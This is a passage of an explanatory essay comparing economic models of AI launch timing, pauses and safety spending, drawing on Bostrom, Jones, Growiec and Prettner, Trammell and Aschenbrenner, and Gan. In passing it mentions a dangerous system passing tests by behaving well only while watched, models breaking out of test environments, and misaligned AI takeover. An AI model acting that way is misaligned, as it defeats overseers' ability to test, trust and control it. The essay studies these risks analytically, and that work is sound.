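A fixed date makes less sense if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In another version of Bostrom's model, the initial risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work lowers the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time.

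Before any testing, the average of the seven risks is 50 percent. If researchers ran one of these crude tests at the very start, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk to about 20 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent. Such tests expose very dangerous systems, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

With tests, the best plan is to let the results decide when to launch, which can make the average wait longer or shorter. In the scenario where safety progress slows to 5 percent a year, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. If progress slows only to 10 percent a year, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent. People do better on average in both cases, because they launch systems that pass early and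 hold back those that keep failing.

Bostrom points out that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test. He also assumes that a dangerous system cannot pass the test by behaving well only while researchers are watching.

Bostrom does not present any of these results as a policy recommendation, because nobody can simply choose a launch date. A badly designed pause might push the work towards less careful developers or the military. It might also come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause later, when it would help. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

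### Who gains from speed, and who from delay

The best wait depends strongly on how long a person would otherwise live. The table applies the formula to people with different life expectancies, again assuming a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year.

| Expected years left without superintelligence | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 10 | Less than a month |
| 20 | 4 years |
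| 40 | 9.5 years |
| 60 | 13 years |

The last row understates how long the young should wait. Under the formula, a person with 60 years left has a 1.7 percent chance of dying each year, but healthy 20-year-olds already have the tiny death rate that Bostrom expects everyone to have after a successful launch. Waiting while they are young barely reduces their chances of survival, so they gain from every year in which safety improves.

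Poor people also have more reason to hurry, because their lives have more room to improve and they tend to die sooner. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life but does not close it. Bostrom therefore argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off should choose an earlier date.

That argument assumes that the poor would get the treatments, which some LessWrong readers doubted. If only 1 percent of people received the 1,400-year life and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the now-or-never limit would fall from 97 to 25 percent. The other 99 percent would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

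Some people feel that about 70 years makes a full life and that more would add little. If so, the best launch date is much later, because the young have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom thinks this intuition confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites evidence that even sick people in their eighties usually want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

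These conflicts affect who should make the decision. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group of leaders may find its own reasons to wait, and the launch may never happen. A leader in poor health might instead launch too early, because they have a personal reason to take risks with everyone else's life.

### Objections

Many critics object that the paper leaves out everyone who is not yet born, and one LessWrong reader called this outlook sociopathic. Bostrom replied that he sees it as only one view that might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several moral theories share the decision, and that he thinks it is useful to work out what each theory implies. He added that he had done the same in earlier papers for the view that counts future people.

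Another reader tested how much the omission matters. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months and could expect to live about 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19 percent to 6 percent. In this example, a little concern for the future is enough to lengthen the wait from months to about a decade.

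Readers disagreed about whether people care that much about future generations. Some doubted it, citing falling birth rates, weak action on climate change and a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Others replied that governments plan nuclear waste storage for centuries ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people alive today lived happily. Bostrom sided mostly with the doubters, noting that governments spend far more on the current population than on the distant future. The evidence suggests that most people care much less about future generations than about their own families, but nothing in the exchange rules out the modest concern assumed in the test.

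People also care about their children. Bostrom says these concerns roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake while they want a faster launch for hers. The mathematician Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this answer is too narrow because it still covers only people alive now. He also thinks that the average person, offered the chance to live to 1,000, would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. If he is right, no curve borrowed from health economics describes what people want.

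Haggstrom is most troubled that the paper does not mention consent. He believes a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A LessWrong reader likewise complained that a planner decides for the patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice, whoever has the right to make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not settle who should decide.

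The 97 percent figure also drew criticism. In his footnotes, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that the simple model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing a risky technology.

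Haggstrom fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally, and he thinks its disclaimers let Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will naturally draw. When a LessWrong reader predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for speed, Bostrom called this plausible and said that staying "on message" was not his strength. Even Haggstrom leaves out context when summarizing the paper. He correctly reports that an immediate launch is sometimes best even at a 95 percent risk, but not that this happens in Bostrom's basic table only when safety never improves.

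Some readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using superintelligence to enslave everyone else. The paper compares only longer life with death. If waiting made permanent servitude less likely, the best date would be later than the tables show.

### What the public thinks of the pace

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and very few think it is advancing too slowly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In that survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said at about the right pace, 2 percent said too slowly and 16 percent were not sure. A YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June had similar results, with 65 percent saying too quickly, 22 percent about right and 1 percent too slowly. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and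 independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Fear of extinction cannot explain most of this. In the same YouGov poll, only 22 percent agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth, and half disagreed. So at least 43 percent think AI is moving too fast but don't share that belief. Gottfried and colleagues found more ordinary worries: 71 percent expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and 67 percent have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Bostrom's calculations include none of these concerns.

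The answers also don't vary by age as self-interest in a longer life would predict. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should be keener on speed than younger people, but YouGov found that 28 percent of adults under 45 call the pace about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Pew's results by age are closer to his prediction, although they concern AI's effects and not its speed. Pew found that 48 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over.

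The polls do not refute the model, because neither pollster asked about a cure for ageing or what risk people would accept to get one. Bostrom would add that people can misjudge their own interests, and an 80-year-old who expects no benefit from AI has no reason to want it sooner. But if a government launched superintelligence early for the sake of people alive today, it would be acting against what most Americans say they want.

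## How much risk of catastrophe is faster growth worth?

Bostrom's calculations mostly weigh the risk of an early death against a much longer life. Economists have similarly asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster income growth. Their answers range from almost none to anything short of certain extinction, mostly because they differ on a few assumptions about the value of money and life.

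### A machine with an off switch

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but might kill everyone while it is running. Society decides how many years to run it and then switches it off for good.

Call the growth rate g, the hazard δ and the number of years T. Consumption per person, meaning the goods and services people use, rises from c₀ to

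c = c₀ × e^(gT),

and humanity survives with probability

S = e^(−δT).

To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c forever. The best T maximizes S × u(c), where u(c) is utility, or how good life is at that level of consumption, and death has a utility of zero.

Each further year adds a share g to consumption and a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

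v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Another year is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g, so society should stop when

v(c) = g / δ.

A typical US estimate puts the value of a year of life at $250,000, and Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6 today. With 10 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent a year, g / δ is 10, so society should switch the AI on and run it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the hazard were 2 percent, g / δ would be 5, which is below v, and society should never switch it on. Jones made up both hazards for illustration.

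How soon v reaches 10 depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists describe this curvature with a number, γ, that also measures how much people dislike risk. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

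Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's. With logarithmic utility, v is 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

| Curvature (γ) | Rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
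|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

A 55-fold rise is about as large as the gap between the United States and the world's poorest countries today. Someone with logarithmic utility would risk everything for another rise of that size, while someone with a γ of 2 would stop within five years.

Rich and poor people would also choose differently. If γ is 2 and the hazard is 1 percent, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption and would want to run the AI for about 11 years. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of their own consumption and would never switch the AI on.

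Jones assumes that the economy stands still whenever the AI is off, which makes the gamble look better than it is. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an EA Forum post that extends the model, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, because people who will get richer anyway have less reason to gamble.

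### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second model, Jones asks whether to adopt an AI that carries a one-time, immediate risk of killing everyone. The AI would raise annual consumption growth from 2 percent to 10 percent or, in the extreme case, make consumption infinite on the first day.

Infinite consumption turns out to be worth surprisingly little. When γ is 2, utility today is 6 and can never rise above 7, however much people consume. Economists call such utility bounded. Jones also gives later years less weight, at a rate of 2 percent a year, partly from impatience and partly because 1 percent of people die each year. The total over the whole future is then 325 without AI and 350 with infinite consumption. The highest acceptable risk, x, solves

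(1 − x) × 350 = 325,

which gives about 7 percent. For 10 percent growth the limit is 4.9 percent, so the step from very fast growth to infinite wealth justifies only about two more percentage points of risk. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to doubt logarithmic utility.

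Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because the ceiling does not limit the value of an extra century of life. If the AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, and the total with infinite consumption grows from 350 to 467. The acceptable risk is then 30 percent. For 10 percent growth it is 29 percent, nearly six times the limit without longer lives.

If distant years count as much as near ones, multiplying everyone's lifespan by k justifies a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 − 1/k, so doubling it justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Bostrom's increase from 40 years to 1,400 justifies up to 97 percent, the same limit as in his now-or-never case. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how much longer people would live and how much weight the distant future deserves.

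Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years, Jones's limit for a γ of 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent, since extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90 percent, but that result depends on the lower death rate making the population grow faster forever. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and the length of each life, doubling that length justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

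### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title refers to the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from people. They argue that explosive growth requires AI to take over the important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would hold the economy back. In their model, explosive growth therefore always carries a risk of extinction or permanent loss of control.

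In the main example, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the curvature is 1.5, and a benevolent planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. The planner accepts the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. The planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction only if the extinction were at least 196 years away. If the yearly danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never accept the AI.

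The 0.28 percent depends heavily on an assumption that Growiec and Prettner do not vary, although they call their results robust to a wide range of assumptions. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive and set utility to zero at that minimum. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. That number looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would mean that a person can survive on one dollar a year. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For an average American, that is about $17 million.

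The next table repeats the calculation with Jones's value of life and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner report that Altman, Amodei and Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25 percent. A planner who would accept at most a 0.28 percent risk would refuse to build the AI on any of those estimates, but one who would accept up to 16 percent would build it on the lower ones.

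Bostrom's result differs more because he counts longer lives, which add nothing to the planner's total in the main calculation. Even when he discounts the future at the same 3 percent, his now-or-never limit is 44 percent. Growiec and Prettner accept that an AI that reduced other causes of death would be more attractive, but point out that AI could also add to them, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

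They also doubt that people's attitudes to ordinary risk carry over to extinction, since a person who dies may leave children behind but extinction leaves nobody. The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks, as Growiec and Prettner suspect of the heads of AI companies. If so, the actual choice could be closer to the top row of the table than to the middle one.

### When faster growth makes people safer

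Jones, Growiec and Prettner all compare risky AI with a safe world without it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reject that comparison. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist, so people who stop developing technology remain exposed to them indefinitely.

Suppose that at the present pace the world faces 50 years with a hazard of 1 percent a year, then 50 years at 2 percent, and then becomes safe. The hazard adds up to 1.5, which makes the chance of catastrophe 78 percent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, each period would last 25 years, and the chance would fall to 53 percent. If technology stopped today, the hazard would stay at 1 percent a year and catastrophe would be certain in the long run. Speed affects whether catastrophe happens unless technology never becomes safe, in which case catastrophe is certain at any pace.

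Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider whether a catastrophe ever happens, but people may also care when it happens. In the same example, doubling the pace raises the chance of catastrophe within the next 30 years from 26 to 30 percent, because the more dangerous period starts sooner. Someone who takes an impersonal view should still prefer the faster path, but a 60-year-old who cares only about living people might not.

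The argument also needs a reason to expect that the danger will pass, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in wealth. They write the hazard as

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where A is the most that society could consume with its technology, x is the share that it does consume, and δ̄ is a constant. Society gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but dangerous process. They assume that β is larger than both α and 1, so that sacrifices can outweigh the danger of new technology. With α = 1 and β = 2, a society whose technology doubles A can halve x, consume exactly as much as before and cut its hazard in half.

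As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and life is worth more, so they have more reason to pay for safety. The same curvature of utility leads people to refuse Jones's gamble. Because richer people pay more for safety, the hazard can rise at first and fall later, as some economists think pollution does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve. Expecting faster growth can also lower the hazard, since people with a better future to protect will make larger sacrifices now.

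The philosopher Thorstad objected to an early version of the model, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. In that version, consumption caused the danger. Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks come from new technology, and that a rich society may not be especially inclined to make that technology safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since revised the model so that danger rises directly with technology, and they find that it can still eventually fall if a sensible planner sets safety policy. Real governments may not behave like that planner. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, argued in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

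Faster growth can also be fatal if safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows in line with the square root of time, humanity may survive forever. If it grows in line with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that catastrophe is certain. Laws and trust between governments may well improve with time in this way, and so might parts of safety research.

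### The safest speed

Developing new technology also creates step hazard, the risk that comes from the experiments themselves. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total, and only giving up experiments for good would lower it. In passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster growth raises step hazard if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace. That could happen if researchers who run twice as many experiments at once have less time to learn from each.

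As an invented example, suppose the world needs 100 years of progress at today's speed to become safe. Existing technology poses a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe a year. Experiments add 0.4 percent a year at today's speed, and four times as much if the speed doubles.

| Speed of progress | Years until safe | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 50 | 57% |
| Today's | 100 | 39% |
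| Half | 200 | 33% |
| A quarter | 400 | 39% |
| None | Never | Certain in the long run |

In this example, the world should slow to half today's speed but no further. If the hazards were reversed, with 0.4 percent from existing technology and 0.1 percent from experiments, the safest speed would be twice today's.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. But the safest rate can be above zero and still be slower than the present one, as in the table, so 2PM, a business newsletter, goes too far in taking the paper to mean that caution should never involve slowing down.

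Pausing frontier AI also differs from stopping all technological progress. The main result in the 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concerns a world where all technology speeds up or slows down together. They say there that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may work better than changing the overall pace. A country could likewise delay its most dangerous AI systems and keep improving everything else. Their argument counts against such a delay mainly to the extent that those systems would have reduced other dangers.

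### Paying with money instead of time

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks what people should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a death risk of about 0.3 percent. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person each year.

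The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety money can buy. Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade, with half of that risk remaining however much is spent. Spending a year's output would remove half of the rest. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average is 8.1 percent, and in a third of cases the best amount is zero. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

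The 15.8 percent does not fit the value of life that Jones uses. At that value, removing the whole risk would be worth $100,000 a person, or about 12 percent of output a year for ten years, but the spending would remove only a third of the risk. The March 2025 draft appears to mix units, valuing life in years of consumption but measuring spending in ten-year periods. With matching units, selfish people facing a 1 percent risk would spend nothing in the main case, and 15.8 percent would be the right answer for a 10 percent risk.

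A risk of 10 percent is in line with AI researchers' estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the mean estimate of existential risk was above 10 percent and the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Large spending on safety can therefore still be justified, but only for people who think the risk is about that high, give weight to future generations, or expect the spending to reduce the risk more than Jones assumes.

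Growiec and Prettner find a far greater willingness to pay. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. In an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, living on an eighth of one's income means being about seven years behind, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. The first years would still be miserable, and a delay of a few years would be much easier to bear if it removed the same risk.

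Spending money on safety research has the advantage that nobody has to wait for the benefits of AI. But it helps only if the research makes AI safer before the dangerous system arrives, and some of what researchers need to learn may take time however much is spent.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table starts from Jones's second model with a γ of 2, AI growth of 10 percent and no gain in lifespan, and changes one assumption at a time. The row on the value of life uses his formula with a new number.

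| Change | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption instead of 10 percent growth | 7.1% |
| A year of life worth twice as much | 2.6% |
| γ of 3 | 1.9% |
| γ of about 1 | 35% |
| AI also halves the death rate | 29% |

Forecasts of economic growth, which economists argue about most, hardly change how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting unless utility is close to logarithmic. The curvature of utility and the prospect of longer lives matter much more.

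Economists can estimate curvature from how people work, save and invest, and Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates are above 1. But those people were choosing between ordinary incomes, and no one has observed a population become 55 times richer in 40 years. Estimates of the value of life have the same weakness. They are good enough to rule out $17 million for a year of an average American's life, but they are little help in predicting what a much richer person would pay.

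Researchers can test whether AI lengthens lives, first through clinical trials and later through death rates. As with the losses from delay, they should count only the years of life that the dangerous system would add to what existing AI achieves.

How much weight to give future generations is a moral choice. The yearly chance that AI causes human extinction is a question of fact, but nobody can estimate it by counting past extinctions. Researchers can count how often models fail safety tests or break out of test environments, and check whether this happens more often when companies hurry. Estimating the chance of extinction from those counts still takes a good deal of guesswork.

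## What does a month of delay buy?

A month of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe only if people use the time to make AI safer or to find out how dangerous it is. Bostrom assumes that risk falls at some rate when he works out how long to wait. Gan asks what makes the risk fall, and what companies and their customers give up for it.

### Three uses for the same chips

Gan models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, it uses 45 percent for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. The company's compute doubles every six months, and each stronger model speeds up the research that produces the next.

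Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which protects people from the current model and from every later one:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Because this reduction lasts, a month of safety research is worth most when a lot of danger still lies ahead.

The government in this model wants to promise a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard per month. The deadline limits how many months late any capability may arrive, so that no rival can take the lead in the meantime. The government has to make both promises before it knows how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of later systems. Whether it can keep both depends on this quantity, called safety productivity.

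Gan's example covers the period from an AI that can do all software engineering by itself to one that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters estimate that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

### The minimum learning time

Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the example would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, catastrophe would come after 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge must reach

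S = ln(57) ≈ 4.05,

which means halving the hazard about 5.8 times.

When 5 percent of the chips work on safety, S grows by 0.086 a month, enough to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Moving every chip to safety research gives it 20 times as much compute, but returns diminish and learning speeds up only 2.74 times, to 0.236 a month. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and the shortest possible time to reach the ceiling is

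4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The deadline allows a delay of 12 months on top of the 18 that development takes anyway, so the company has 30 months. That is enough if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes (the "fitted productivity"), because the minimum is then 17.2 months. If it were half as productive, the minimum would double to more than 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any policy. To keep both, productivity must be at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

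The actual requirement is higher, because a company that uses all its chips for safety research throughout the period has none left to build the final model.

Staying within the ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If the companies ran exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The policies that Gan studies are much safer because they stay far below the ceiling for most of the period.

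### Learn first, then replay

One policy, which Gan calls learn-then-replay, comes close to the theoretical minimum. For the first year, the company stops improving its models and puts every chip into safety research. It then does the development it would have done at full speed, exactly a year late. By then the company has more chips, and that development needs only an eighth of them, so the rest can stay on safety research.

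The policy keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times that value, another policy might keep both, but Gan has not found one.

At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure assumes the higher, fitted productivity. At 0.69, the risk at full speed would be about 88 percent, so the comparison understates the benefit of learn-then-replay.

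Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the five-year value because AI becomes much more useful later. At full speed, the first two years provide only about 7 percent of the five-year total. A business or patient who needs help during those two years still gets none from AI.

The company can give customers more if it is sure that safety research works well. The next table compares three versions of the policy, with risks calculated using the fitted productivity.

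| Policy | Productivity needed | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare chips to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% of chips to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then 5% of chips to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

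Over five years, the cheapest version costs customers less than a third as much as the safest one, but it exceeds the ceiling if safety research is even slightly less productive than the forecasters expect.

Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no chips of its own, for example because companies learn by studying the models that customers use. That assumption may not hold in the safest version, where the company has no customers for 30 months. If all of the learning that needs no chips stopped, the productivity needed would rise from 0.69 to about 0.85.

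### What if the risk is lower?

The forecasters' 75 percent is a judgment, and it is higher than the other estimates Gan cites. Another forecasting group gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. When Gan reruns the example with lower risks, the ceiling falls in proportion. The last two columns of the table follow from Gan's formulas.

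| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Matching ceiling per month | Risk left by the safest version, at a productivity of 0.69 | Minimum learning time if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 8% | 17.2 months |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 1.7% | 10.5 months |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.6% | 6.2 months |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.3% | 3.2 months |

With the matching ceilings, the productivity requirements stay at 0.57 and 0.69 in every row, and customers still give up 13 percent of five-year services. Gan presents this as a sign that the results are robust, which is true of the feasibility of the two promises but not of the safety gained. Giving up the same share of services reduces risk by about 67 percentage points in the first row and by fewer than 5 in the last.

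A government that kept the original ceiling could meet it much more easily if the danger were lower. At a full-speed risk of 10 percent, about six months of safety research could be enough, and productivity could be as low as 0.21 of the fitted value.

Gan also tries a slower, 36-month development period. The productivity requirements fall to 0.50 and 0.59, since there is more time to learn. Customers then lose 43 percent of five-year services under the safest version, because they get nothing for four of the five years.

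### How productive is safety research?

According to Gan, nobody has measured safety productivity in units of hazard. Gan instead fits the value to another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that policy as one extra year of ordinary safety research at the start. For the risk to fall to 40 percent, that year has to remove about 64 percent of all later hazard, which determines the fitted productivity.

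An earlier guess at how fast research reduces the risk was far lower. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated a 50 percent risk from a superintelligence built that year and assumed that each year of research would lower it by about one percentage point. In Gan's terms, the first year would remove about 3 percent of the hazard, roughly one thirty-sixth of the fitted speed, and the minimum learning time would be about 50 years instead of 17 months.

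McAleese called the guess very uncertain and gave reasons it could be wrong in either direction. Researchers may run out of easy problems, but the number of researchers may also grow, and their work should become more relevant as the systems they study become more like the dangerous ones. According to Amodei, safety researchers can do much more with today's models than they could a few years ago. If so, the 2022 guess is probably too low for today, but the fitted value could still be wrong.

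Researchers would also have to know how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. If half of it stopped working by the end of the development period, learn-then-replay would need a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. Carryover is easier to study than the chance of catastrophe, because a company could check whether a method that prevents a kind of failure in one model still prevents it in the next. This check would cover only failures that researchers know how to provoke.

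The wrong rule can do harm if safety research is unproductive. Suppose the risk at full speed is still 75 percent, but safety research works only a quarter as well as the forecasters think. A company that slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling would fall 52 months behind, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 95 percent. The monthly hazard would be lower but would last so many more months that the total risk would be higher.

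Rules that set how a company divides its chips have the opposite weakness. Their dates are fixed, but nobody knows in advance how much they will reduce the risk. In Gan's example, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of chips and reserving 25 percent for safety delays development by a year. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted estimate, this lowers the risk by 15 points. If safety research achieved nothing, the same division would raise the risk by 5 points, because people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

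### Pause early or late?

The benefit of pausing development for a month is the knowledge gained in that time multiplied by all the remaining hazard, but the pause also exposes people to the state hazard of the model they keep using during it.

At the start of Gan's example, the remaining hazard adds up to 1.386. A month of ordinary safety research removes about 0.119 of it, while the existing model adds only 0.002 in that time. By month 15, a month of research removes 0.090 and the existing model adds 0.051. Just before month 16, the hazard added exceeds the hazard removed, so a pause makes catastrophe more likely. By then the model in use is very dangerous, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

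Bostrom gives roughly the opposite advice, which is to build quickly and pause just before launch. This assumes that safety progress speeds up sharply late in the process and that the finished system does no harm during the pause. In Gan's analysis, models can do harm throughout, and at full speed three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

Gan tests how much Bostrom's point about late research could matter. In the scenario, a company pauses for a year, moves its capability chips to safety research and then resumes. If safety research is equally productive throughout, pausing immediately is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best if safety research is three times as productive on the final models as on the first ones. Waiting is better only if, in addition, half of the early knowledge becomes useless along the way.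 The best pause then starts after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate one.

In this model, choosing the best month matters much less than pausing at all before the last few months. Bostrom's burst of progress could be larger than threefold, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

A ceiling on the hazard gives a government even less time to wait. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling after 13 months, and a later pause cannot undo that. The government would therefore have to pause while the models still looked fairly safe, when a pause is hardest to justify to the public.

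### The compute overhang

Companies can keep buying chips during a pause. Critics of pauses fear that the resulting stock of unused computing power, called a compute overhang, will cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left idle under an international agreement could lead to very fast development once the agreement expires. Bostrom also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

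The fear is reasonable if companies go straight back to using their chips as they did before the pause. After a year's pause, a company in Gan's example has four times as many chips. If it again devotes half of them to capability research, that research starts off twice as fast as it would have without the pause. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final model by only about five months.

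Learn-then-replay avoids the jump because the company resumes at the original speed and puts the extra chips into safety. Most of the protection therefore comes from the same overhang that critics fear. Gan's policy needs someone to enforce this division of chips both during and after the pause, which may be difficult because safety research can look much like capability research.

In the model, a pause can lower risk even if the company catches up quickly afterwards. If safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would still lower the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 points. People would spend that year with a fairly safe AI system, and the company would then move quickly through the dangerous stages, so people would be exposed to each dangerous system for less time. A year's pause that began in month 15 would raise the risk by almost 8 points, because people would spend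 that year with a much more dangerous system.

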